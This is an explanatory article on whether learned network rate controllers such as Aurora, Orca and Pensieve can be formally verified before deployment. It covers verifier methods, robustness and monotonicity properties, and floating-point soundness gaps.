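# Can a Learned Network Rate Controller Be Verified Safe Before Deployment?

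## What a learned rate controller does, and what "safe" means for it

A rate controller is software that decides how fast a computer sends data into a shared network. Engineers usually write these controllers by hand as short sets of rules. In a learned rate controller, a trained neural network makes the decision. It receives recent measurements of the connection, such as delay and loss, and returns a new sending rate or, for video, the quality at which a player should fetch the next few seconds. Learned controllers have often done better than hand-written ones on average, but an operator running one on an important network also needs to know how it behaves in untested conditions. How much of that anyone can verify before deployment depends on what the controller does and how "safe" is defined.

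### How flows share a link

Computers send data in packets, and a flow is the stream of packets from one sender to one receiver. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. On most paths one link, the bottleneck, limits all the flows that cross it, and no central authority divides its capacity among them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) points out that each sender typically picks its rate without being told how many others are competing, when they come and go, which rules they follow, or how large the link and its buffer are. The sender has to infer all of this from the acknowledgements it receives.

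A bottleneck link of 30 megabits per second (Mbps) forwards 2,500 packets of 1,500 bytes each second. If the round-trip time on the empty path is 40 milliseconds, 100 packets in flight are just enough to keep the link busy. A sender controls this number through its congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data it may have in flight. A window of 50 packets leaves half the link's capacity unused. A window of 200 delivers data no faster than a window of 100, because the extra 100 packets wait in the buffer in front of the link. This wait adds 40 milliseconds of queueing delay, which also affects every other flow through that buffer. Once the buffer is full, the router drops packets, and the senders notice the missing acknowledgements.

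Cubic, the default controller in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, treats packet loss as a sign of congestion. Its standard, *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues), specifies that a sender that detects a loss cuts its window to 0.7 of its size and records the size at which the loss occurred, W_max. The window then regrows along a cubic curve. Its size t seconds after the cut is C(t − K)³ + W_max, where K is the time the curve takes to return to W_max and C sets how aggressively the window grows. For example, a window of 100 packets drops to 70, grows quickly at first, slows near 100, and then speeds up again to probe for new capacity.

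The rule has two well-known weaknesses. First, a loss-based sender slows down even when packets are lost for reasons unrelated to congestion, as happens on radio links. Cardwell, a Google engineer who works on a rival controller, says that with 1% loss on a 100-millisecond path, such a sender sustains at most 3 Mbps, regardless of the link's capacity. Second, when the buffer is large, the sender gets no sign of congestion until the buffer is full, which can add seconds of delay.

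BBR, short for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time", instead builds a small model of the path. According to the comments at the head of its Linux source file, *Bottleneck Bandwidth and RTT (BBR) congestion control*, it multiplies the highest delivery rate over the last ten round trips by the lowest round-trip time over the last ten seconds, then scales the product by a gain to get the window. On the example link, that product is 2,500 packets per second × 0.04 seconds, or 100 packets. The core of the Linux version does not react directly to loss or delay. The current draft specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), adds the loss rate to the measurements that feed the model.

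### Reinforcement learning

Designers of learned controllers mostly use reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule by trial and error. At each step t, the sender observes a state s_t (its recent measurements), takes an action a_t (a change of rate), and receives a reward r_t, a number that scores the result. The policy π is the function from states to actions, here a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This matters because a sender that overshoots gets more throughput at once but more delay and loss afterwards. In trials by Jay and colleagues, training with γ = 0 never produced a useful policy, while γ = 0.99 produced a good one quickly. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues,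 2026) observes that most such systems run deterministically after training, so the same measurements always give the same action. The policy is then an ordinary mathematical function that can be analysed. But because training maximises an average over the networks it sampled, a policy can have an excellent average and still do something absurd in a state that rarely came up.

### Aurora, Orca and Pensieve

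Much of the research on verifying learned controllers returns to the same three designs.

Aurora, by Jay and colleagues, controls the sending rate directly. It divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each. The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval so far in the connection. The latency gradient is how fast latency is rising or falling. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. Zangooei and colleagues, who later checked a retrained Aurora, describe the inverse ratio, so more loss lowers it instead of raising it. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons takes a short history of these statistics and outputs a single number, a. Aurora multiplies its rate by (1 + αa) if a is zero or positive and divides it by (1 − αa) if a is negative, where α is 0.025.

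Suppose Aurora is sending 2,500 packets a second over the example link. Latency has risen from 40 to 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of 1.25, and the receiver has acknowledged 123 of the last 125 packets, a sending ratio of about 1.02. If the neural network returns a = −2, the new rate is 2,500 / 1.05, or 2,381 packets a second, and the queue begins to drain. If it returns a = +2, the new rate is 2,500 × 1.05, or 2,625. The link cannot carry the extra 125 packets a second, so queueing delay grows by 50 milliseconds for each second at that rate. Single steps are small by design, and with a = −1 Aurora needs fifteen intervals to cut its rate by the 30% that Cubic takes off its window after one loss.

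The controller's reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a proportion. One extra packet per second therefore offsets 10 milliseconds of added latency, and two offset an added percentage point of loss. The formula has no term for other senders' traffic, and the training simulator had only one sender at a time, on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with latencies of 50 to 500 milliseconds.

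Orca, which Soheil Abbasloo, Chen-Yu Yen and H. Jonathan Chao published in 2020, keeps Cubic running and corrects it. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which builds a certified training method on top of Orca, describes the mechanism. Cubic adjusts the window as usual, and at regular intervals a neural network takes in throughput, loss rate, queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and the smoothed round-trip time, and returns a number a between −1 and 1. Orca then sets the window to 2^(2a) times the one Cubic proposes. If Cubic proposes 100 packets, a = 0 leaves the window at 100, a = 0.5 makes it 200, and a = −1 and a = 1 make it 25 and 400. On the example link, a window of 25 packets uses a quarter of the capacity. A window of 400 puts 300 packets in the buffer, if they fit, and adds 120 milliseconds of delay. One Orca decision can therefore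 have a much larger effect than one Aurora decision. The factor of four limits only a single correction. Cubic continues from the corrected window, so several corrections in the same direction can compound. Orca's reward rises with throughput and falls with loss and queueing delay, measured against the best throughput and delay seen so far.

Pensieve works one level higher. It decides which version of a video the player should request and leaves the ordinary controller underneath to send the packets. A video service splits each video into chunks and encodes each chunk at several bitrates. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) uses chunks of about four seconds and bitrates of 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second in its experiments. Pensieve's inputs are the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the sizes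 of the next chunk at each bitrate, the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. One common form of its reward adds up the chunks' bitrates in Mbps and subtracts the size of every change in bitrate. It also subtracts 4.3 for each second of stalled playback, which cancels the gain from one chunk at the highest bitrate.

The effect of a bad choice is easy to calculate. On a 2 Mbps connection, a four-second chunk at 4,300 kilobits per second takes 8.6 seconds to download. With six seconds of video in the buffer, the picture freezes for 2.6 seconds. At 1,850 kilobits per second, the same chunk arrives in 3.7 seconds and the buffer grows slightly. Emptying the buffer also forces the controller to choose low quality for the following chunks.

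### Properties an operator might require

A property is a statement about behaviour that is precise enough for a check to confirm or refute. "The controller is safe" is too vague to be one. The concerns that recur in the literature become properties once they have numeric limits. The letters in the table stand for these limits, which an operator has to choose.

| Concern | Statement to check | Subject |
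|---|---|---|
| The rate recovers after a bad period | Within T seconds after a disturbance ends, the flow again carries at least a share u of the capacity open to it | Policy and network together |
| Queueing delay stays bounded | Delay in the bottleneck's buffer never exceeds D milliseconds, or exceeds it for at most a share p of the time | Policy and network together |
| No flow starves | Among flows that always have data to send, none gets more than r times the throughput of another over T seconds | Policy and network together |
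| Small measurement errors do not reverse a decision | For every state x in a stated range and every error s of at most ε per input, π(x) and π(x + s) have the same sign, or differ by at most d | Policy alone |
| Existing traffic is not harmed | A Cubic flow competing with the learned controller keeps at least a share h of what it would get against another Cubic flow | Policy and network together |

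Learned controllers can fail at recovery, even though it sounds like a modest requirement. In one trace that Yang and colleagues examined, queueing delay was low and Cubic computed windows above 100 packets, but Orca kept reducing them to below 50, leaving most of the link unused for a long stretch. In the formula, Orca's neural network kept setting a below −0.5 when it should have been zero or more.

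The buffer's size caps queueing delay. A full buffer of 1,000 packets on the example link drains in 0.4 seconds, so no controller can cause a longer queueing delay there. Whether delay stays within a limit D therefore depends on the controller only if D is below that cap. The evidence needed also depends on whether delay must "never" exceed D or only "rarely". A test can estimate how often delay exceeds D, but only an argument covering all cases can support "never".

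Hand-written controllers can also cause starvation, in which one flow gets almost none of the capacity while another gets most of it. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, traced it to controllers that settle into a narrow band of queueing delay. Such a controller has to fit a very wide range of rates into a small range of delays, so a small error in measuring delay causes a very large change in rate. For example, a controller might set its rate to 100 Mbps divided by the queueing delay in milliseconds. If two flows share a queue with a delay of 2 milliseconds, but a wireless link holds up one flow's acknowledgements for another 8, that flow's sender computes 10 Mbps while the other computes 50. The paper also proves that when delays unrelated to congestion vary by more than twice the width of the band, some pattern of them drives one flow's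 share arbitrarily low compared with the other's.

*Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) limits this result to controllers that both bound delay and converge in this way. An algorithm that bounds delay without converging might avoid starvation. MIT EECS's *Researchers discover major roadblock in alleviating network congestion* also leaves open that a different class of algorithm could avoid it. The result applies equally to learned controllers that meet both conditions, but someone would have to establish whether a given one settles into a narrow band.

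Measurement errors are routine because receivers delay acknowledgements, and acknowledgements also meet congestion on the way back. For Orca, Yang and colleagues require that an error of up to 5% in the input change the window by no more than 1%. Zangooei and colleagues test whether a small error reverses the direction of Aurora's rate change. They count a violation only when the error moves the average action from at least +0.25 to at most −0.25, or the reverse. At that threshold, with α at 0.025, a rise of about 0.6% in the sending rate becomes a similar fall. A single reversal of that size would hardly affect the traffic, but it becomes a problem if similar errors keep pushing the rate the same way, which a test of one step cannot show.

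Training provides less assurance about harm to existing traffic than about any other safety property. Jay and colleagues warn that their controller might treat older protocols badly, and that one trained in competition with them could learn to cause packet loss, because loss makes the others back off and frees capacity. Cubic, for comparison, has a built-in rule for coexisting with Reno, the older family of controllers it replaced. It keeps a running estimate of the window Reno would have and follows that estimate whenever its own curve would give less, which protects Cubic's share. To avoid taking too much, Cubic grows its window more gently on the slower and shorter paths where Reno does well. Xu and colleagues base their claim that the two share acceptably on analysis, simulation and more than a decade of use on the public Internet, and no new learned controller has been in use that long.

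### The policy and the closed loop

Only one row of the table concerns the policy alone. A property of the policy has the form "for every input x in the range X, the output π(x) is acceptable", or compares the outputs for two neighbouring inputs. Checking it requires only the neural network's weights and a range of inputs, not a link, buffer or competing flow. Yang and colleagues use another such property for Orca. The window must not grow if queueing delay, scaled from 0 to 1, has been at or above 0.75 over the last several steps, and it must not shrink if the delay has been at or below 0.25 over those steps.

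The other four rows concern the closed loop of policy and network, in which each action changes the next measurements. The network's condition at step t, written n_t, consists of the queue length, the link capacity and the windows of the other flows. The controller receives only a partial measurement x_t of n_t and takes the action a_t = π(x_t). The network then moves to n_(t+1) = F(n_t, a_t, w_t), where w_t covers everything outside the sender's control, such as a new flow arriving or a radio signal fading. A property of the loop is a statement about the whole sequence n_0, n_1, n_2, ... for every permitted starting point and every permitted sequence of disturbances. Proving one requires writing down F and specifying which disturbances are permitted, and the proof holds for networks that fit that description.

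A policy can pass checks on its outputs alone and still fail when it runs in the control loop. Zangooei and colleagues note that a neural network with a constant output is trivially robust, since input errors can't change its output. If Aurora always outputs a = 0.1 and uses 40-millisecond intervals, it doubles its sending rate about every eleven seconds, however much traffic is already queueing. A less extreme policy satisfies the rule "never speed up when delay is high" but slows only slightly when it is, with a = −0.01. Starting from 2,625 packets a second on the example link, it takes 195 intervals, nearly eight seconds, to stop the queue from growing. By then it has added about 200 milliseconds of delay without breaking the rule.

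Conversely, a check over a wide range of inputs may find a violation in a combination of measurements that the loop never produces. Zangooei and colleagues argue that covering too many combinations doesn't invalidate a proof of safety, and that an analyst can narrow the range to exclude implausible ones. They are right, but deciding which combinations are implausible requires knowing how the network responds to the controller, so the analyst still needs a model of the loop, though perhaps only an informal one.

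An operator of critical infrastructure cares mainly about the loop because its promises to users are about how the loop behaves. For example, a network that carries ambulance dispatch messages or readings from electrical substations has to deliver them within a certain time, even on bad days. Users don't care about properties of the policy, such as the sign of a, but these are still useful to the operator because they are much easier to check and a violation points to a concrete defect before any traffic is at risk. They are evidence that the operator can keep its promises only to the extent that someone can show that acceptable single decisions lead to acceptable delay and throughput in a network with other senders.

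### What a failure costs

Most errors of a rate controller are reversible. The sender retransmits lost packets, a full buffer on the example link empties in less than half a second once senders hold back, and a frozen video resumes. An operator can therefore tolerate brief errors that an engineer at a chemical plant could not, since opening the wrong valve there can do permanent damage. The operator can also try a controller on a small share of real traffic and withdraw it if it performs badly. Errors are more worrying when they last, like Orca's long stretch at a low rate, or when they affect many machines at once. Copies of one policy on thousands of machines have the same weights, so if an event puts them all in the same unusual state, they may all make the same mistake. Some of the harm also falls on people who share a link with the controller but didn't choose to use it.

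The comparison with a plant is no longer reassuring when the network carries a plant's own data. Suppose a monitoring system must receive each reading within 100 milliseconds, and its packets cross the example link while an Orca sender holds a window of 400. Transit takes about 20 milliseconds and the queue adds 120, so every reading arrives late while the window stays at that size. A person downloading a file over the same link would probably not notice the delay.

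## Proofs about a single decision of the policy

A verifier is a program that checks whether a property of the policy holds for every input in a range, including inputs that testing would miss. It searches the range for an input that makes the policy's output violate the property.

Suppose an operator wants Aurora never to speed up while the latency ratio is between 2 and 5. The verifier searches for an input with latency ratios in that range, and any permitted values for the other measurements, at which the action a is above zero. Any such input is a counterexample, which the operator can feed to the policy to reproduce the bad action. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the entire range. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) posed questions in this form in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, which they believed was the first work to apply formal verification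 to deep reinforcement learning.

The neurons make this search hard. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the sum through an activation function. These policies usually use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If no ReLU switches between on (positive) and off (zero) over a range of inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can search quickly. Over wider ranges, many ReLUs switch. A network with 256 ReLUs has 2^256 combinations of on and off, or about 10^77. Most of these can never occur, but the verifier still has to rule them out. Kazak and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

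### How a verifier searches

Interval arithmetic avoids going through the combinations by computing only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. These bounds can be wider than necessary. For example, suppose a toy network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, so that y is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately, and since each lies between 0 and 1, it bounds their difference between −1 and 1. To reach the upper bound, x would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

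Splitting the range reduces the error. For x between 0 and 0.5, each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so the bounds on y are −0.5 and 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, each term lies between 0.5 and 1, and the bounds on y are the same. Two pieces halve the error, and four pieces halve it again, to 0.25. An interval-based verifier therefore needs four pieces to prove that y never exceeds 0.3. If it runs out of time after two, it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, even though the property is true. Failing to prove the property does not show that it is violated, because a violation requires a concrete input for which y exceeds 0.3, and no such input exists.

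Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving every range once gives 512 pieces for a policy with nine inputs and about 34 million for Pensieve, which has 25. Practical verifiers therefore split selectively and use tighter bounds. They fall into three main families. The same toy network shows how these differ if x runs from −1 to 1, so that the ReLUs can switch.

Marabou uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. To look for a y above 0.3, such a verifier can start with the linear conditions, without yet enforcing the ReLUs. It might try x = 0, with one ReLU outputting 0.4 and the other 0, which breaks the rule that ReLU(0) = 0. To resolve the conflict, it considers two cases. Both ReLUs output x when x is zero or positive, and both output 0 when x is negative.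 Either way, y is 0, so it cannot exceed 0.3 and the property holds.

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a switch z that must be 0 or 1. It writes the ReLU's input as r − s, where r is the output and neither number is negative. In the toy network, r can be at most z and s at most 1 − z. If z = 1, s is 0 and the input passes through unchanged, and if z = 0, the output is 0. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi or CPLEX first allows fractional values of z, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and the highest possible y is then 0.5. Once the optimiser forces the switches to 0 or 1, the highest y drops to 0.

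Alpha-beta-CROWN combines bound propagation with branching. It propagates bounds through the network as straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α between 0 and 1. If y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), setting α = 0.5 gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5, while interval arithmetic gives 1. The program adjusts slopes such as α to tighten the bounds. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into branches and includes each branch's condition in the calculation. Splitting at x = 0 makes the bounds exact because ReLU is a straight line on each side, so both branches give y = 0.

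With unlimited time, each family can in principle answer a question like this about any ReLU network. Users usually set a time limit, though, and a query that reaches it ends as "unknown".

### Early checks of known situations

Kazak and colleagues built a tool called Verily on top of Marabou and used it to check Pensieve in two situations where the right choice seemed obvious. In the first, one chunk was left to play, the buffer was quite full, and the recent chunks were all high quality and had each arrived in under four seconds, so Pensieve should have requested high quality again. In the second, the buffer was almost empty and recent low-quality chunks had arrived slowly, so Pensieve should have stayed at low quality. Verily found counterexamples to both requirements. In 55 of the full-buffer counterexamples, Pensieve dropped to the lowest quality.

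Realistic inputs were also hard to describe in the Pensieve check. A chunk's download time multiplied by its throughput must equal its size, but Marabou did not support multiplying two variables. Kazak and colleagues instead used 160 queries for each property, each of which fixed the download times and limited throughput to values that matched them. This kept the counterexamples realistic but left all other download times unchecked.

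They also examined Custard, a congestion controller that Jay and colleagues had described in 2018, to see whether a Custard flow alone on a link could stay far below the link's capacity forever. This would happen if, after a period of constant rate, constant latency and no loss, the policy left the rate unchanged. The next measurements would then be identical, and so would every later decision, so checking one decision was enough. Verily found no such state, and each query took about a minute. The result does not exclude a flow that cycles among several low rates. Detecting that requires chaining decisions together, which Verily could do for short sequences and a later tool, whiRL, took further.

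Kazak and colleagues warned against using their negative results to judge the deployed systems, some of which have hand-written rules that override the neural network. Their check of a cloud scheduler is still useful to designers because it showed that changing inputs included only to visualize the system's state could trigger a bad decision.

In 2021, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska used mixed-integer programming in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* to measure how much input error a Pensieve decision could tolerate. They started from one fixed input and searched for the smallest error that would change the chosen bitrate. With steady throughput and an average buffer, that error was 8.1% of each input's range. In a situation from the test data where the policy's choice between bitrates was close, it was 4.2%. To within the search's precision of 0.1 percentage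 points, any smaller error around those inputs provably left the decision unchanged.

In one check, they let all of Pensieve's download-time measurements take arbitrary values and searched for a change in its decision. After an hour, the solver had found none but had not covered every possibility, so the result was "unknown", meaning that the decision might or might not be able to change. When they let only the four most recent measurements take arbitrary values, the solver proved within seconds that the decision could not change.

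Dethise and colleagues also followed up an observation that Pensieve almost never chose 1,200 kilobits per second. They proved that this bitrate never has the highest probability when the last four throughput measurements are all exactly 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. The policy still chose it occasionally, but only because it picked bitrates at random, weighted by their probabilities. A version that always takes the most probable bitrate would never choose 1,200 under those measurements, although they seem to call for it, and an average score would hardly reveal this.

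### Comparing two copies of the policy

Zangooei and colleagues describe this earlier work as limited to point properties. That is mostly fair, although the result about 1,200 kilobits per second left 21 of the 25 inputs free. The greater limitation is that the analyst had to know the right action, or at least a wrong one, in advance, and nobody knows this for most combinations of throughput, delay and buffer. But people do know how a decision should change when the inputs change. For example, the video bitrate shouldn't fall if a connection gets slightly faster.

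The tool diffRL checks how much a policy's action can change when its input changes. It compares two copies of the policy, one given an input x from a stated range and the other given x + s, where s is a small change. A symbolic property requires f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every permitted x and s, where π(x) is the policy's action on input x, f measures how far the two actions differ, and d is the tolerance. For robustness, each feature of x may move up or down by at most ε, and f is the size of the difference between the two actions. For monotonicity, the analyst lets selected features move in one direction only, and f measures only changes of action in the wrong direction.

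The toy network is a small example of this comparison, with s = 0. It shows why the task is hard for methods that rely on bounds, which can easily lose the information that the two copies receive nearly the same input.

Policies that choose from a list need one more step. Pensieve has an output neuron for each of its six bitrates and picks the bitrate whose neuron has the highest value. Verifiers work best when the query specifies which output is highest, but here that depends on the input. diffRL therefore lists every pair of choices that would violate the property and runs a separate query for each pair. For example, one query checks whether the first copy can choose 4,300 kilobits per second while the second, with slightly higher measured throughput, chooses 300. The property holds exactly when every pair is impossible, so checking the pairs separately gives the same answer as checking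 the whole property.

Zangooei and colleagues analysed CMARS as well as Aurora and Pensieve. CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among "slices", which are groups of users with similar needs. They set ε to 0.01 and limited each query to 600 seconds. They recorded a query as safe if the verifier proved the violation impossible, unsafe if it found a counterexample, and unknown if time ran out.

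| Policy | Inputs | Change of action that counts as a violation | Queries per monotonicity property | Queries for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | Three or more bitrate levels | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS with 15 outputs | 19 | 8 or more units | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS with 30 outputs | 19 | 16 or more units | 105 | 210 |
| Aurora | 9 | Mean action moves from at least +0.25 to at most −0.25, or for robustness also the reverse | 1 | 2 |

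These numbers are manageable because networking policies are small and have few possible actions. The three Pensieve properties produce 24 queries in total, so one verifier would finish in four hours even if every query ran to its time limit.

### Aurora: proved in the middle, violated at the edges

Aurora's robustness property is the ban on reversals described earlier. The two monotonicity properties rule out Aurora switching from speeding up to slowing down because network conditions improve, with either a higher share of acknowledged packets or a lower latency ratio.

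Zangooei and colleagues first restricted each input to the middle 70% of its range. Marabou, mixed-integer programming and alpha-beta-CROWN all proved all three properties for these restricted inputs. All three properties were false over the full ranges, but only mixed-integer programming found counterexamples. The other two methods ran out of time on every property. An analyst who used only Marabou or only alpha-beta-CROWN would have proved the properties over the restricted ranges without learning that they were false over the full ones.

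The 70% coverage figure applies to each input separately. Aurora has nine inputs, so the proved region is 0.7^9, or about 4%, of the volume of all possible inputs. For Pensieve, covering 80% of each range amounts to about 0.4% of the volume, and covering 60% amounts to about 0.0003%. These volumes don't show how often the policy's inputs fall inside the proved region, which could be nearly always or very rarely.

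The proof may cover very little of the controller's normal operation. The latency ratio can't fall below 1, and if its range runs from 1 to 5, the middle 70% begins at 1.6. On the example link, with its 40-millisecond round trip, the proof would cover nothing below 64 milliseconds, so it would leave out the short queues that a good controller is meant to maintain. It would also leave out the top of the range, where congestion is worst. An operator could rely on such a proof only by also checking, while the controller runs, that every input is still inside the proved region.

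The counterexamples over the full range are easier to interpret. Each is a pair of inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in every measurement but whose mean actions differ by at least 0.5. Anyone with the network's weights can reproduce these counterexamples, but real traffic may never produce such inputs.

### Pensieve: model size and further training

Zangooei and colleagues compared two Pensieve networks, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries unresolved on the property that higher measured throughput should not sharply lower the bitrate. An operator who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose the smallest policy that performs well enough.

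They also verified the policies at several points during training. The larger network mostly violated the throughput property less often as training went on, but a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that a verifier had proved safe became unsafe after more training. A proof therefore applies only to the weights that were verified. An operator who retrains a policy every month on fresh traffic needs new proofs every month, even if the policy's reward has increased.

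Running more than one verifier helped considerably. Marabou couldn't process Pensieve's architecture, which left two methods. Of the queries that at least one of them resolved, the other ran out of time on about 60% for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one. More computing power might also help, since the experiments ran on a CPU server and alpha-beta-CROWN is designed to use graphics processors.

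Some of the Pensieve counterexamples may describe impossible situations. The throughput property raises measured throughput while holding download times and every other input fixed. But Kazak and colleagues had found that throughput and download time are linked by chunk size, which is their product. Without a constraint that enforces this link, a verifier can return a chunk whose throughput and download time don't match its size. Narrowing the input ranges is not enough to exclude such cases, because a range limits each variable separately. The constraint requires multiplying two variables, which Marabou could not express in 2019.

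### The wireless allocator

The most extreme counterexample came from CMARS. In a network with little traffic and few active devices, the policy allocated 3 of 30 units of radio capacity to a slice. After its inputs, which are scaled from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.001, it allocated 29. In a busier network, with queues about half full, a small input change cut another version's allocation from 9 units to 1.

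The first of these may do little damage while the network is quiet, since few other users need the capacity. The cut from 9 to 1 is more troubling because it takes capacity away from a slice with traffic waiting. Both show how a policy that picks from a list can jump between distant options, since two of them may have almost equal scores and a tiny change in the inputs then decides between them. Aurora has a single continuous output, so it has to pass through the values in between, though that output can evidently still change steeply.

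Among the CMARS versions with 15 outputs, the three-layer one had substantially more violations than the two-layer one, and more unresolved queries. Mixed-integer programming was the only method that resolved every query on the two-layer versions. On the three-layer version with 15 outputs, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than mixed-integer programming did. No verifier was best throughout, so a report that a tool found no violations is of little use unless it also states how many queries were left unresolved.

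### What these proofs leave out

The Aurora results apply to a substitute network, because the original uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function that many verifiers could not handle. Zangooei and colleagues instead analysed a retrained network with ReLUs and wider layers, with 128 neurons each instead of 32 and 16. The substitute performs comparably but may behave differently in rare states, so neither the proofs nor the counterexamples carry over to the original. Kazak and colleagues had made the same replacement for Custard.

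This obstacle is shrinking. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list tanh among the functions that alpha-beta-CROWN, the winning tool, can process. The competition also adopted a new format for stating properties. It can describe several networks at once, which is needed to compare two copies, and nonlinear relations between variables, which are needed for a realistic Pensieve input. A tool may accept such a problem and still not solve it in time, but an operator with a tanh policy no longer has to begin by replacing it.

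The properties also concern only Aurora's mean action, which can differ from the action it takes. The neural network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Aurora draws its action from that distribution. Zangooei and colleagues set their threshold at μ = 0.25 so that a violation would noticeably affect the drawn actions. By the formula in their appendix, the probability that the first copy draws a positive action and the second a negative one is at least Φ(μ/σ)², where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5, this is 0.69², or about 48%, although the paper's main text gives about 40%.

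Either figure should be compared with the rate of reversals that random drawing causes on its own. If the mean stays at 0.25 for both copies, so that the policy doesn't react to the error at all, the first draw is positive and the second negative in 0.69 × 0.31, or about 21%, of cases. A violation at the threshold roughly doubles this rate. If the operator switches off random drawing and always uses the mean, the baseline is zero and a violation reverses the decision every time.

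Even a policy with a constant output satisfies these properties, so they are informative only about a policy that has already performed well. Experts also have to write the properties, and the choice of ε, d and the input ranges can determine whether a policy passes. With a tolerance of 27 units instead of 16, the jump from 3 to 29 would have passed. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that software could propose monotonicity properties by searching recorded traffic for inputs that consistently push the action in one direction. But if a policy consistently responded to an input in the wrong direction, the software would propose a property that matched the wrong response, so someone would still have to review the proposed properties.

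Researchers can also train the network on counterexamples, and some build the verifier into training. In either case, the finished weights still need to be verified.

### Real numbers and deployed code

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and rounds after each operation. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2^24 + 1 exactly. The order of operations can also change the result. With 64 bits and downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

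Floating-point rounding can break a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Jia and Rinard, showed how to find inputs that violate the guarantees of verifiers that ignore rounding. Dethise and colleagues considered the issue negligible for their work because their solver was accurate to 10⁻⁸. But a precise solver only improves the proof about the real-number network, without changing what the deployed network computes.

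In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the deployed network. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. They also built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic operations. Such a network behaves well in the version the verifier analyses but can behave arbitrarily badly on the target machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

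Those networks were deliberate sabotage, so the result matters most to an operator who receives a policy from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. For an honestly trained policy with a few hundred neurons, rounding errors will normally be tiny. They should hardly affect the Aurora properties, because a violation there requires a difference of 0.5 between two mean actions. Policies that choose from a list are more sensitive to rounding. If two Pensieve bitrates have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the policy selects, and the selected bitrate may be several levels away from the one in the proof. An analyst can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property, in which the forbidden choice must score below the best choice by more than any possible rounding error. This requires a reliable limit on that error for the machine that runs the policy.

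The verification competition has faced the same problem. In earlier years, its judges accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input range, and the judges run it through one fixed version of the software that executes the network. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still change with the details of the execution.

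An operator can also use its own deployed code as the reference. A single run is enough to check a counterexample, but a proof is much harder to transfer because it covers infinitely many inputs, which cannot all be replayed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes attempts to solve this problem by verifying the program that implements the network, usually in C, with its actual arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, which bounds the rounding error by representing numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places. Policies as small as Aurora are plausible candidates for it.

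## Proofs about the controller and the network together

A proof about single decisions, even one that carries over to the deployed code, does not cover the closed loop of controller and network. Measurements reach the controller late, and a queue accumulates the effects of many past rates, so a series of sensible decisions can still cause bad behaviour.

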